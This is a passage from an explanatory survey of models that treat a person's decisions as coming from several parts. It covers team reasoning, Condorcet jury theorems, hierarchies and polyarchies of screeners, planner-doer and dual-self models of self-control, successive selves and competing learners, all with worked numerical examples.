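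Michael Bacharach and Robert Sugden proposed that the players use *team reasoning*. Each player asks "What should we do?" rather than "What should I do?", finds the best combination of choices, and plays their part in it. *Theories of team agency* (2007) presents this as an inference with explicit premises. Roughly, if we are a team, if each of us wants what is best for the team, and if both choosing Hi is best for it, then I should choose Hi.

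Bacharach and Sugden disagree about what a team reasoner should do when the other player may not be one. In the *prisoner's dilemma*, two players each get 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. If the team's goal is the highest total payoff, a team reasoner in Bacharach's theory cooperates even with someone who is certain to defect, because a total of 5 is better than a total of 2. In Sugden's theory, players join in only if everyone benefits and they have reason to expect the others to join in too. In *Team reasoning and intentional cooperation for mutual benefit* (2014), Sugden replaces the shared utility function with common interests and lets players follow existing practices. Gold and Colman point out that both players choosing Lo can then count as a solution to Hi-Lo, so this version no longer explains why people choose Hi.

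Team reasoning keeps the idea that an agent chooses the best means to its goals, but allows the agent to be a group. Individual reasoning is the special case of a team with one member. The theory doesn't tell anyone whether to think as a member of a team. Gold and Colman doubt that this kind of rationality can settle the question, because we must already have adopted somebody's goals to judge which unit should decide. They compare this to treating a person as a series of momentary selves. The momentary self makes each choice, but most people don't think its goals should take priority over those of the whole person.

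Team reasoning does more than change the payoffs. If each player assigns 1 to the outcome where both choose Hi and 0 to every other outcome, an individual reasoner can also choose Hi, since it is never worse than Lo and sometimes better. But we could explain both players choosing Lo by assigning 1 to that outcome instead. Because this method can fit any prediction, it doesn't explain why people choose Hi. It also removes the original players' preference for both choosing Lo over failing to match. Changing the payoffs is easier to justify when they are sums of money, which may leave out things the players care about, such as taking part in what a group does.

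### Testing for team reasoning

In Hi-Lo, a team reasoner and someone who expects the other player to choose at random both choose Hi, so the game can't be used to tell them apart. In *Focal points revisited*, Bardsley and Ule (2017) therefore used a game in which two people each pick a whole number from 1 to 10. If the numbers match, both win that amount, and otherwise both lose the larger number. A team reasoner picks 10. Someone who expects a random choice does best by picking 2 or 3, which lose 5.2 on average, compared with 8 for picking 10.

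Of 44 subjects, 64% chose 10 and 7% chose 2 or 3. When a computer picked the other player's number at random, only 14% chose 10, so most subjects weren't choosing it just because it stood out. Bardsley and Ule then made the best number for the pair harder to find and moved it to 7, 8 or 5, and between 46% and 50% of subjects still chose it. These results are good evidence against the theory that people reply to random play, but they leave many choices unexplained.

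If people coordinate through team reasoning, those who feel more like members of a group should use it more. Thom, Afzal and Gold (2022), in *Testing team reasoning*, asked participants to choose the same card as an unseen partner. In a typical case, three cards were worth 10 points and one was worth 9, and the players could not tell the 10s apart. If both pick a 10 at random, they match a third of the time and expect 3.33 points each, so a team should choose the 9.

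Among 632 online participants, those who felt closer to their partner were slightly more likely to make choices that fit team reasoning (the correlation was 0.18, or about 3% of the variation). An attempt to increase closeness failed, so the experiment doesn't show that closeness causes team reasoning. In a second experiment, 46.4% of people paired with strangers used a team-reasoning strategy, but only 20.6% of those paired with friends did. Thom and colleagues suggest that friends tried to predict each other instead.

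Team reasoning may also occur when interests partly conflict. In *Novel evidence of team reasoning in spatially-framed experimental bargaining games* (Isoni, Poulsen and colleagues, 2025), 100 people played 24 games in which two players each claimed valuable discs on a grid. Players earned the value of the discs that only they had claimed. Claiming everything is the dominant strategy for an individual, but if both players do it, neither gets anything. Depending on the game, 35% to 63% of players claimed everything, and more than half did so in only four games. Most of the others claimed a share that would divide the discs as equally as possible without wasting any.

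Other theories fit some of these choices. In strong Stackelberg reasoning, players choose as if the other player could foresee their choice and would make the best reply to it, which also leads to Hi in Hi-Lo. *Strong Stackelberg reasoning in symmetric games* found evidence that some players reason this way, or in a way that has the same effect. These experiments therefore don't show that people usually think as members of a team, but they make it hard to explain everyone's choices as replies to random play.

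### Combining fallible judgements

Members of a team may also disagree about a fact because each has imperfect evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* traces the first mathematical treatment of this to Condorcet in 1785. Suppose three members vote on a yes-or-no question and each is right with probability 0.6. The majority is right if all three are right or exactly two are:

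0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.216 + 0.432 = 0.648.

If each member is right with probability 0.6, the majority of a five-member team is right with probability about 0.683, and the majority of a 101-member team with probability about 0.98. This assumes that the votes are independent, meaning that whatever the right answer is, one member's mistake doesn't make another's more or less likely. If all the members copied the same newspaper, the majority would be right with probability 0.6, however large the team. The members must also do better than chance. If each is right with probability 0.4, the majority of a three-member team is right with probability only 0.352.

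Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) say that voters' independence is "notoriously violated", and prove a version of Condorcet's jury theorem in which large groups are better than small ones but still fallible. For example, suppose the evidence is helpful in three quarters of cases and misleading in the rest. Each member is right with probability 0.7 when it is helpful and 0.3 when it is misleading, or 0.6 overall. A majority of three is then right with probability 0.642. The majority of a very large group is almost always right when the evidence is helpful and almost always wrong when it is misleading, so its overall accuracy can't exceed 0.75.

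Majority voting treats both answers alike, but mistakenly accepting a bad project may cost more than rejecting a good one. Sah and Stiglitz (1984), in *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, compare two ways to organise fallible screeners. In a *polyarchy*, any screener can approve a project. In a *hierarchy*, a project needs approval at every level. Suppose each screener independently approves good projects with probability 0.8 and bad ones with probability 0.3:

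| Structure | Good projects approved | Bad projects approved |
|---|---|---|
| One screener | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Polyarchy of two | 1 − 0.2² = 0.96 | 1 − 0.7² = 0.51 |
| Hierarchy of two | 0.8² = 0.64 | 0.3² = 0.09 |
| Majority of three | 0.896 | 0.216 |

Compared with the hierarchy, the polyarchy approves an extra 32% of good projects and an extra 42% of bad ones. If a good project gains as much as a bad one loses, the polyarchy is better when more than about 57% of projects are good. If a bad project loses twice as much as a good one gains, that threshold rises to about 72%. Sah and Stiglitz think the conditions favouring polyarchies are more plausible, even when screeners adjust their standards to the structure they work in.

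Three screeners deciding by majority make fewer errors of both kinds than a single screener, but they need more evaluations. In a hierarchy, the second screener evaluates only the projects the first has approved, and in a polyarchy only those the first has rejected. Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, hierarchies and polyarchies*, therefore weigh the gains from further evaluations against their cost.

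We can also nest these structures. If we replace each member of the committee of three with another committee of three, it approves 97% of good projects and 12% of bad ones. A hierarchy of hierarchies approves fewer projects of both kinds than a single hierarchy, and a polyarchy of polyarchies approves more of both than a single polyarchy. Ioannides (2012), in *Complexity and organizational architecture*, finds committees superior in this respect. None of the structures needs a manager who sees all the evidence. Even the top screener in the hierarchy can only approve or reject what the lower one has approved.

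### How hard it is to find the best plan

In the evening example, each part has two possible observations and two possible actions, so it has four possible rules, and the pair has 16 possible plans. If each part instead makes five such choices in a row and remembers everything it has observed, its rule must cover 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 + 32 = 62 possible histories. Each part then has 2⁶² possible rules, and the pair has about 2 × 10³⁷ possible plans.

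A single agent can avoid searching through every plan by summarizing its observations as current probabilities and working backwards from its last choice. This is harder for team members, because each must also consider what the others may have observed and how they will respond. *Sufficient Statistics for Team Decision Problems* notes that finding the best plan is *NP-hard* in general, even when each member makes only one choice. This means that no known method solves every case in time that grows only as a fixed power of the problem's size.

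The problem is even harder when the team makes repeated choices. *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* studied teams whose actions change the situation they face next. Even with two members and a limited number of steps, the problem is *NEXP-complete*, meaning it is among the hardest problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in exponential time. No method can solve every case in polynomial time, and if EXP and NEXP are different classes of problems, as most computer scientists believe, the worst cases take more than exponential time. By contrast, a single controller who can always see the whole situation can find the best plan in polynomial time. Some teams also have much easier problems, for instance when their members barely affect each other.

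We can still describe the team as one agent using the *common information approach*, in which we imagine a planner who knows only what all the members know. The planner chooses a rule for each member instead of an action, and can work backwards as a single agent would. The problem is still hard, because the planner has to choose among an enormous number of rules. *Common Information Approach for Static Team Problems with Polish Spaces* (2023) applies this approach to teams that choose once.

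The description therefore predicts what a team will do only if somebody has found the best plan or the members have reached it by trial and error. Members who improve their rules one at a time may instead stop at a plan like always resting. An observer who saw the person rest every evening might conclude that the person didn't care about deadlines, when both parts did care but had never changed their rules together.

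## Models with one manager over the parts

A manager could tell Work and Rest to change their rules at the same time, which would get them out of a habit like always resting. Several economists model a person as having such a manager, a component that has its own objective and governs the others. The manager in these models can rarely dictate what the person does, because it usually has to act through parts that want something different or know something it doesn't.

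### The planner and the doers

In *An Economic Theory of Self-Control*, Thaler and Shefrin (1981) divided a person into a far-sighted planner and a series of short-sighted doers. Their model is about people who fail to carry out their best plans even when they can work them out (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, 2017).

Shefrin and Thaler (1978) had already set out the mathematics in a working paper of the same name. Each period t has its own doer, which decides how much to spend, cₜ. The doer cares only about its own satisfaction, Zₜ(cₜ), which always rises with spending. The planner spends nothing itself and has a utility function V(Z₁, …, Z_T) over the doers' satisfactions. Left alone, the first doer would borrow against all the person's future income and spend everything at once.

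The planner has two ways to prevent this. It can impose a rule that limits what a doer can spend, such as a ban on borrowing. Or it can change what a doer wants, for instance by making it feel guilty about each dollar it spends. Guilt leaves the doer free to choose but reduces its enjoyment.

Suppose a person has $8 to spend over two days. A doer who spends c dollars gets a satisfaction of 2√c, and the planner adds up the two doers' satisfactions. Guilt subtracts a fixed amount from a doer's satisfaction for each dollar spent. Guilt strong enough to make the first doer stop at c dollars also halves that doer's satisfaction, to √c.

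| Planner's method | Spending on days 1 and 2 | Satisfaction on days 1 and 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $8, $0 | 5.66, 0 | 5.66 |
| Best use of guilt | $1.60, $6.40 | 1.26, 5.06 | 6.32 |
| Carrying only $4 on day 1 | $4, $4 | 4, 4 | 8 |

Guilt is better than nothing, but the rule is better still because it doesn't spoil the first day. Rules often need outside help, though, and it is hard to list every legitimate exception in advance.

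Shefrin and Thaler compare the planner to the owner of a bank who screens loan applicants with a scoring formula and an interview. The interview is worth its cost because it picks up things the formula misses. If the owner hires an equally skilled loan officer, the owner may do better to drop the interviews, because the officer doesn't keep the profits and may become careless or dishonest. As a compromise, the owner can let the officer decide only when the score is close to the cut-off, or forbid loans to friends. Shefrin and Thaler expect people to manage themselves with similar rules. As evidence, they mention students who turn down subsidised loans at 3% interest even though they could put the money in a savings account for a sure gain. A personal rule against borrowing would explain this, but so would a dislike of debt in a person with no planner.

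In *Changing Utility Functions and Two-System Economic Models*, Shefrin (2025) calls the planner-doer model the first formal economic model of two systems in one decision-maker. Shefrin argues that this approach describes people's decisions better than models in which a person's successive selves play a game with no planner.

### Self-control as a cost

Shefrin and Thaler left open exactly how much utility is lost by controlling a doer. *A Dual Self Model of Impulse Control* (Fudenberg and Levine, 2006) specifies this loss. In the model, a patient long-run self plays a game against a series of short-run selves, each of which lives for one period. All the selves enjoy the same things, but a short-run self ignores the future. In each period, the long-run self first chooses how much self-control to use, which changes the short-run self's preferences and makes both of them worse off. The short-run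 self then acts. The long-run self can't commit to its choices in advance.

Fudenberg and Levine proved that this game has the same outcomes as a single maximisation problem. Each short-run self simply picks what it likes best after the long-run self has changed its preferences. The long-run self can foresee this, so it can in effect choose any action and pay the lowest cost that will make the short-run self take it. In the simplest version, the person maximises the expected value of

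Σₜ δᵗ⁻¹ [u(aₜ) − γ(mₜ − u(aₜ))].

Here u(aₜ) is the enjoyment from the chosen action, mₜ is the most enjoyment any available action would give, δ is the discount factor, and γ measures how hard self-control is. The utility lost to self-control is proportional to the enjoyment the person gives up.

In the evening example, we can treat Rest's utilities as the enjoyment tonight and Work's as the discounted benefits later. Working then scores 10 − 8γ, resting scores 8, and half-and-half scores 7 − 5γ. The person works if γ is below ¼ and rests if it is above. They would make the same choices by maximising a weighted sum with weight 1 on Work and 1 + γ on Rest. A proportional cost of self-control therefore has the same effect as extra weight on Rest in Harsanyi's sum.

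This equivalence fails if the cost rises more than proportionally with the enjoyment given up. Suppose the cost is 0.05 times the square of that enjoyment, and a better half-and-half evening is worth 5 to Work and 4 to Rest. If the person can't rest all evening, working scores 10 − 0.8 = 9.2 and half-and-half scores 9, so they work. If they can rest all evening, working scores 10 − 3.2 = 6.8, half-and-half scores 9 − 0.8 = 8.2, and resting scores 8, so they do half of each. The chance to rest all evening makes them work less even though they don't take it. Fudenberg and Levine favour a cost of this kind because experiments suggest that people find temptation harder to resist when their minds are busy with something else.

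Fudenberg and Levine also apply the model to saving. If enjoyment is the logarithm of spending and the cost is proportional, the person saves a constant share of their wealth,

δ / (1 + γ(1 − δ)).

With δ = 0.9, this is 90% if self-control is free, 82% if γ is 1 and 60% if γ is 5.

The person can avoid needing self-control by deciding how much to spend in a place where there is nothing to buy. In a bank, the short-run self can't spend anything, so it doesn't care how much cash the person withdraws. The long-run self withdraws the amount it wants spent that night, and the short-run self spends all of it at a nightclub. Savings are then the same as if self-control took no effort. But if the person unexpectedly wins a small amount at the nightclub, they spend all of it there.

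The dual-self model helps explain a puzzle about risk. Many people turn down an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $105. The economist Matthew Rabin calculated that someone who does so at every wealth level below $350,000 should, with $340,000, also turn down an even chance of losing $4,000 or gaining $635,670, which hardly anyone would do. In the model, a person judges the small gamble against the cash in their pocket and, with logarithmic utility, rejects it if they are carrying less than $2,100. They judge the large gamble against their whole wealth and accept it if they have at least $4,026.

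However, the bank device makes self-control too easy. If we add a short period before every purchase in which the person decides what to buy, the short-run self has nothing at stake in that period, and self-control takes almost no effort. Fudenberg and Levine (2012) concede in *Timing and Self-Control* that the standard model is too sensitive to such details, and show that the problem disappears if the short-run self cares at least a little about what comes next.

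### Temptation in a single agent

*Temptation and Self-Control* (Gul and Pesendorfer, 2001) reaches a similar formula without assuming any selves. In its main example, a person wants a vegetarian lunch but knows in the morning that they will crave a hamburger at noon. That morning, they choose a *menu*, the set of meals available to them at lunch. If they prefer a menu with only the vegetarian dish to one with both dishes, the hamburger is a temptation. If they also prefer the menu with both dishes to one with only the hamburger, they expect to resist the temptation.

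Gul and Pesendorfer put four axioms on preferences over menus of lotteries. The first three are the familiar ones: completeness with transitivity, continuity, and independence. The fourth is new:

- *Set betweenness*: if menu A is at least as good as menu B, then the menu that combines them is no better than A and no worse than B.

A person who never felt tempted would find the combined menu exactly as good as A, since they could ignore the extra options. Set betweenness allows the extra options to do harm. It follows from assuming that an option the person doesn't choose can never help, and that only the most tempting option on the menu does harm.

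Preferences satisfy the four axioms exactly when there are utility functions u and v such that the value of a menu A is

U(A) = max [u(x) + v(x)] − max v(y),

where x and y each range over the options on the menu. The function u ranks options when the person can commit to one in advance, and v measures how tempting they are. Gul and Pesendorfer interpret the formula as a description of someone who chooses the option with the highest u + v and pays a cost equal to the temptation they resist.

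| | u | v | u + v |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vegetarian dish | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Hamburger | 2 | 3 | 5 |

With these numbers, the person resists the hamburger. The menu with both dishes is worth 6 − 3 = 3, compared with 6 for the vegetarian dish alone and 2 for the hamburger alone. If the hamburger's v were 5, the person would choose it, and the menu with both dishes would be worth 2.

The proof derives u from the values of menus with one option. It derives v from menus that pair an option the person would choose with one that tempts them, using how the menu's value changes as the tempting option varies. Set betweenness then implies that every finite menu is exactly as good as some menu of one or two of its options, so the formula extends to larger menus.

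Gul and Pesendorfer admit that temptation may not always work like this. If temptations add up, a menu with a salad, a hamburger and a cake could be worse than both the menu without the cake and the menu without the hamburger, which violates set betweenness. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2009), in *Temptation-Driven Preferences*, argue that set betweenness rules out plausible and important kinds of temptation, and propose two other axioms instead. Noor and Takeoka (2009), in *Uphill Self-Control*, keep set betweenness but drop independence, which lets resisting become harder as a person needs more self-control.

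### Two selves or one

The formula contains two utility functions, but Gul and Pesendorfer interpret it as describing one agent rather than two selves. This agent has the same preferences in the morning and at noon, and dislikes being tempted. They see a practical advantage in treating the person as one agent, because removing an unwanted temptation is then clearly an improvement. If the person consisted of several selves with different preferences, removing the hamburger would clearly help only if it made every self better off.

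Bénabou and Pycia, in *Dynamic Inconsistency and Self-Control*, showed that a struggle between two selves leads to the same preferences over menus. At lunchtime, a Doer who cares only about v competes with a Planner who cares about u + v. Each spends mental effort, and its chance of winning equals its share of the total effort. In the example above, the Doer gains 3 if the person eats the hamburger, while the Planner gains 1 if they eat the vegetarian dish. In equilibrium, the Doer spends three times as much effort as the Planner and wins with probability ¾. In the morning, the person judges lunches by u alone, so the menu with both dishes is worth ¼ × 6 + ¾ × 2 = 3, the same as in Gul and Pesendorfer's formula. The two methods give the same value for every menu.

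The theorem therefore can't show whether there are two selves or one agent with a cost, but the two accounts predict different behavior at lunch. Gul and Pesendorfer's agent always eats the vegetarian dish and suffers for it, while Bénabou and Pycia's person eats the hamburger three times out of four. An observer could tell the accounts apart by also watching what the person eats, but not from the choice of restaurant alone.

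Fudenberg and Levine's model is harder to distinguish from a single agent. When the cost of self-control is proportional, the model satisfies Gul and Pesendorfer's axioms, and its long-run self incurs a cost to override the short-run self, just as a single agent incurs a cost to resist temptation. Fudenberg and Levine accept that their model could equally describe one self made of two interacting subsystems. They prefer to speak of two selves partly because this lets them use introspection and evidence from the brain to decide what form the cost should take.

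### When the manager knows less than the parts

In the models so far, the manager knows everything it needs to know about the parts. *The Brain as a Hierarchical Organization* (Brocas and Carrillo, 2008) models two brain systems, one of which lacks information that the other has. If the systems also differ in how far they look ahead, the uninformed system does best by tying consumption to labour in every period.

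Suppose only a short-sighted system can tell whether a film tonight would be worth 6 or 2 to it, and each hour of work lowers its payoff by 1. If the far-sighted system asked for the film's value, the short-sighted system would always report 6. But the far-sighted system can offer a film in return for three hours of work. The short-sighted system accepts if the film is worth 6, because it still gains 3, and refuses if the film is worth 2. The offer is incentive-compatible, and it resembles the rules people make for themselves about earning a treat.

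Brocas and Carrillo also show that this arrangement makes people less impatient about delays further in the future, a pattern that other models have to assume. If the systems instead disagree about how strongly to want something, the best rule is a cap on consumption.

A manager can also use caps to share resources among several parts. In *Resource Allocation in the Brain* (Alonso, Brocas and Carrillo, 2011), a coordinator divides a limited supply of oxygen and glucose among three brain systems working on different tasks. It aims to maximize their total performance, but two of the systems have private information about their needs. The best procedure guarantees each system a minimum and gives a system more only if another doesn't use its full allowance.

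In a simplified case, two systems share 12 units and each is guaranteed 6. If they need 3 and 10, they get 3 and 9. If they need 8 and 10, they get 6 each. Neither can gain by misreporting its need, because a system performs best with exactly what it needs and can't raise its own cap by asking for more. If the coordinator knew that the needs were 3 and 10, it might prefer to share the shortfall and give them 2.5 and 9.5, but if it did this based on the systems' reports, both would have a reason to exaggerate. Private information therefore leads to perfect performance on easy tasks and poor performance on hard ones. Alonso and colleagues think this matches experiments in which people do two things at once.

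A very simple process can do the coordinator's job. Alonso and colleagues show that the coordinator can send resources at set rates, detect which systems use them up and then decide whether to send more, without querying the systems or calculating their needs.

### Ego, Hot and Cold

In most of these models, the manager represents the person's long-term interests, but in *Allocation among multiple selves* (Liu, Friedman and Weidenholzer, 2025) it has no tastes of its own. This manager, called Ego, divides a budget between an impulsive self, Hot, and a more sensible one, Cold, to maximise a weighted average of their utilities. Each self spends its share on an ordinary good and a temptation such as chocolate. Both selves like both goods and enjoy whatever the other buys, but Hot cares more about the temptation.

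In one example, Hot wants to spend 70% of the whole budget on the temptation and Cold wants to spend 40%. If Cold controls 80% of the money, it gets the split it wants, because it can adjust its own purchases to make up for Hot's. If Cold controls only 20%, Hot gets the split it wants for the same reason. If Cold's share is between 30% and 60%, each self spends all its money on the good it cares about more, and neither gets the split it wants.

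Liu and colleagues proved that Ego always picks a share in this middle range. If the person is buying Hot's favourite combination, a small change toward Cold's favourite barely hurts Hot but clearly helps Cold. The reverse is true at Cold's favourite. With equal weights, Ego gives Cold about 46% of the budget in this example, so the person spends about 54% on the temptation.

Hot and Cold each buy only one good, but the person ends up with a moderate mixture. A single agent that maximised the same weighted average would buy the same mixture, so someone who saw only the person's total purchases would have no evidence of three selves. We could detect the division only if we could see which self spent what, as we can when a chief executive divides a budget between two departments.

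### An evolutionary case for hierarchy

Bisin and Iantchev (2010), in *Evolutionary Selection of Modular Decision Architectures*, ask why a mind would have one manager over its parts. They compare two ways to connect three modules. In the unitary design, all the modules influence each other and produce one action together. In the hierarchical design, two advisers each recommend an action without consulting the other, and a third module follows whichever recommendation is closer to its own rough idea of what to do. Suppose the best action is 10, the advisers recommend 10 and 4, and the third module's own idea is 8. The third module then chooses 10, the best action, because it is the recommendation closer to 8.

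Harmful mutations gradually damage both designs. Every mutation affects behaviour in the unitary design, but in the hierarchical design a mutation in an adviser has no effect if the manager follows the other adviser, and a mutation in the manager has no effect if both advisers are right. Bisin and Iantchev proved that in a stable environment, a population with the hierarchical design grows faster in the long run. In a changing environment, the unitary design responds more accurately but uses more energy, so the hierarchical design needs to be precise enough to notice important changes. Disagreement between advisers can then be useful, because it makes animals behave differently from one another, and some of them will suit the new conditions.

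The argument gives a reason to expect modules and internal conflict, but it depends heavily on how Bisin and Iantchev define the two designs. The hierarchy benefits from a spare adviser, and they assume the unitary design can't have anything similar. The argument is also weak support for a planner, because the manager makes no plans and only compares two suggestions with its own.

### Who manages the manager

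Most of the managers described above get their objectives from the parts. The planner's objective depends on the doers' satisfactions, the coordinator's on the systems' performance, and Ego's on Hot and Cold. Such a manager is an aggregation rule with the power to carry out its decisions, and it raises the same problem as Harsanyi's theorem, which is where the weights come from. Liu and colleagues, for example, can say what Ego will do with any given weights, but not why it has those weights.

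If the manager instead stands for one side of a conflict, we need a reason to put that side in charge. Shefrin and Thaler give the example of a man who at three in the afternoon prefers fish for dinner, but by dinner time always prefers meat. It isn't obvious which he should buy at three. But someone who always orders too much when hungry, and recognises that hunger distorts their judgement, has good reason to phone the restaurant in advance. So the earlier preference deserves priority only if the person thinks it is the right one, not merely because it came first.

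A further objection is that if people need a planner because they give in to temptation, the planner might also give in and need a manager of its own. Thaler and Shefrin, like Fudenberg and Levine, avoid this regress by assuming that the far-sighted self is never tempted. Their explanation of imperfect self-control therefore relies on a part of the person that has perfect self-control.

Positing a manager is harmless if it is much simpler than the person. Bisin and Iantchev's third module only compares two recommendations, and Alonso and colleagues' coordinator only has to detect which systems have used up their supplies. Neither needs a manager of its own. But Fudenberg and Levine's long-run self has to solve a lifetime planning problem, so it is at least as complex as the person whose behaviour it explains. It makes more sense to treat it as a summary of how the person chooses than as a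 part we could hope to find.

Even a manager with sound goals may do harm by controlling the parts too tightly. An informal proposal from agent foundations contrasts *managed* subagents, which work within limits that another agent sets and can change, with *unmanaged* ones, which can pursue their goals however they like. Suppose a person who wants caffeine starts a subagent whose goal is to get coffee. If the coffee machine is broken and the person settles for tea, managing the subagent prevents it from dragging them to a café. But limits that block a few unwanted actions usually block many useful ones too, so closely managed subagents tend to be weaker. The proposal supports this only with personal observation, but the bank owner faces the same trade-off, because a strict scoring rule prevents dishonest loans but also leaves unused what the loan officer learns in interviews.

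Some critics doubt that the proposal applies to people. They think a person plans for only one goal at a time, while the other goals merely compete for attention. If so, the wish for coffee needs no supervision, because it will lose its influence as soon as the person thinks about tea.

The proposal's alternative to control is to trust subagents that already value honesty and cooperation. Shefrin and Thaler mention a similar method, in which the planner persuades a doer to enjoy saving for its own sake. A doer with that taste will save even when no one is watching, and it could have acquired the taste from its upbringing, without any planner.

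## Models without a manager

Some models have no planner and explain a person's choices by how the person's parts respond to each other. An early example is Strotz's model of a consumer whose plans change over time. In it, the consumer is a series of selves, one for each date, and each self controls only what the consumer does on its own date.

### Successive selves

Suppose a benefit D days away is worth its full value divided by 1 + D. Resting on Tuesday evening brings an immediate benefit of 6, while working then brings a benefit of 10 on Wednesday.

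| | Resting on Tuesday | Working on Tuesday |
|---|---|---|
| Value to Monday's self | 6/2 = 3 | 10/3 = 3.33 |
| Value to Tuesday's self | 6 | 10/2 = 5 |

Monday's self wants the person to work on Tuesday, but Tuesday's self will rest. This reversal couldn't happen if each day of delay reduced a benefit's value by the same percentage.

People who don't foresee the reversal keep making plans and breaking them. Strotz thought that people who do foresee it can either bind their later selves or choose the best plan that those selves will carry out. For example, Monday's self could bind Tuesday's self by inviting a friend to study on Tuesday. Suppose the invitation is worth −0.2 to Monday's self and makes resting on Tuesday worth only 4 to Tuesday's self, because the friend would be disappointed. Tuesday's self then works, and Monday's self gets 3.33 − 0.2 = 3.13 instead of 3. The economist Robert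 Pollak, who corrected part of Strotz's mathematics in 1968, found that foresight doesn't always change behaviour. If enjoyment is the logarithm of spending, people who foresee their changes of mind spend exactly as much each day as people who don't.

The psychiatrist George Ainslie argues that willpower is a bargain among these selves. Suppose there are four evenings in a row like Tuesday. The first evening's self values the possible plans like this:

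| Plan | Value to the first self |
|---|---|
| Rest on the first evening, work on the other three | 13.83 |
| Work on all four | 12.83 |
| Rest on all four | 12.5 |

The first self would most like to rest and have the later selves work. But if it expects them to follow its example, it has to choose between working on all four evenings and resting on all four, so it chooses to work. With only three evenings, it would rest, because resting on all three is worth 11 and working on all three is worth 10.83.

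The selves are in much the same position as players in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each cooperates because it expects a lapse to end the cooperation, so no planner has to enforce the deal. The deal collapses if the selves all know which evening is the last. The last self will rest whatever the others did, so the self before it has less to lose by resting, and the same reasoning works back to the first evening. Ainslie's account also explains why people prefer rules with clear limits. If tonight's self can call tonight an exception, it can rest without expecting the later selves to do the same.

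The philosopher Michael Bratman objected that tonight's choice might be evidence of what the person will do later without influencing it. Working tonight just to get good news about the future would then be odd. The bargain makes more sense if later selves use the person's record to predict what the others will do, because tonight's choice then affects their decisions.

### Optimism and Pessimism

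Selves can also compete within a single decision. Many people prefer bets with known odds to bets with unknown odds, which economists call *ambiguity aversion*. But the same people may prefer the unknown odds when they bet on something unlikely. Chandrasekher, Frick and colleagues (2022), in *Dual-Self Representations of Ambiguity Preferences*, model both attitudes as the outcome of a game between two selves, Optimism and Pessimism. The value of an option f is

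W(f) = max over P in 𝒫 of [min over μ in P of E_μ[u(f)]].

Here 𝒫 is a collection of sets of beliefs, and each belief μ is a probability distribution over states of the world. Optimism moves first and picks a set P from 𝒫 to maximize the option's expected utility. Pessimism then picks the belief in P that minimizes it.

Suppose an urn contains balls of ten colours in unknown proportions. Optimism can pick any colour and exclude all beliefs that give it a probability below 20%. If the person bets on red, Optimism picks red, and the bet is worth a 20% chance of winning. A known urn with equal numbers of each colour offers only 10%, so the person prefers the unknown urn. If the person can bet on five colours together, Optimism can still guarantee only 20%, while the known urn offers 50%, so the person prefers the known urn.

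*Randomization and ambiguity perception* (2025) uses the same model to explain why people might avoid bets that depend on two unknowns. Half the balls in an urn are red or blue, and the other half are green or purple. Let b be the share of all balls that are blue and g the share that are green. The first bet has an expected payoff of 50 + 200g, and the second has 50 + 100b + 100g. If each colour made up a quarter of the balls, both would be worth 100. But Optimism can fix only one of the two unknown shares at a quarter, and Pessimism then sets the other to zero. The first bet is still worth 100 because it depends only on g, but the second is now worth 75.

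Chandrasekher and colleagues proved that preferences fit this model exactly when they satisfy five axioms. They must be complete and transitive, satisfy a form of continuity, and include at least one strict preference. An option that is at least as good as another in every state must be at least as good overall. The fifth axiom, *certainty independence*, is a weak form of independence. It requires only that the ranking of two options stay the same when both are mixed in the same way with the same lottery of known odds.

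The theorem doesn't show that anyone contains an optimist and a pessimist, because an earlier theorem, cited by Chandrasekher and colleagues, shows that all such preferences also fit a formula with no game in it. In that formula, a single person averages an option's best and worst expected utilities, with weights that can differ from one option to the next. The preferences also depend on the rules of the game. In *Hoping for the best while preparing for the worst* (2024), the optimistic and pessimistic selves must agree before the person ranks one option above another, so some options remain unranked, as in a veto committee.

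### Why a good design might include conflict

Livnat and Pippenger (2006), in *An optimal brain can be composed of conflicting agents*, analysed decision-making systems mathematically and found that, under natural physiological limits, the best possible system can contain selfish agents in conflict with each other. This can be true even if the whole system has a single purpose. Conflict that looks wasteful can therefore emerge even when natural selection acts only on the whole system.

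A simple example shows how limits can have this effect. Suppose an animal has to choose between eating and hiding. Eating is worth 1 or 3 to it, depending on its hunger, and hiding is worth 0 or 2, depending on the danger. All four combinations are equally likely. Each part of the animal can read only one signal. With a single part, which reads either hunger or danger, the animal gets at most 2 on average. With two parts, one reads hunger and pushes for eating, while the other reads danger and pushes for hiding. Each pushes as hard as its action is worth, and the stronger push wins. The animal then always makes the better choice and gets 2.25 on average, even though the first part pushes for eating when hiding would be better.

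The example depends on the limit, because a part that could read both signals would do just as well without any conflict. We could also describe the two parts as a team in Marschak's sense, whose members honestly report how urgent their needs are, so whether they are selfish depends partly on how we describe them. Livnat and Pippenger's result shows that conflict can be part of an optimal design, but it doesn't show that conflict exists in human brains or that any particular conflict is useful.

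### Competing for control

Humphrys's *The general form of a Society of Mind based on Reinforcement Learning* turns this kind of competition into a learning algorithm. In it, a mind consists of many learners, each with its own rewards. Each learner suggests an action and has a *W-value*, roughly the amount it expects to lose if another learner decides. The mind takes the action suggested by the learner with the highest W-value.

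In the evening example, Work would lose 10 if the person rested and Rest would lose 8 if the person worked, so the person works. Humphrys calls the principle "Minimize the Worst Unhappiness". With half-and-half, Work would lose only 6 and Rest only 5, but the rule doesn't consider that option because neither part suggests it. Like a weighted sum, the rule depends on how we compare the parts' scales.

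The learners adjust to each other without an organiser. A learner's W-value falls, and it stops competing, if another learner already serves its goal better than it could. If damage removes the better learner, the W-value rises again and the old skill returns. A learner that watches for disasters can leave control to the others until danger is near. Dividing the work this way can also save memory. In a task where a simulated creature carries food to a nest, a single learner that sensed everything relevant would need 1,620 stored values, while two competing learners needed 261. *How Organisms Gained Causal Independence and How It Might Be Quantified* describes a wider literature of simulations in which actions emerge from internal competition and no executive module chooses among them.

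A learner that could exaggerate its W-values would do so, because it loses nothing by raising them. Markets deal with this by making the parts pay for their bets. In *Garrabrant induction*, the parts are traders who buy and sell shares in mathematical statements, and the prices represent the whole system's beliefs. A price of 0.75 means that the system assigns the statement a 75% probability of being true. If a statement and its negation are both priced at 0.6, a trader can sell one share of each for 1.2 in total and will have to pay out only 1, whichever is true. Trades like this push the prices towards consistency.

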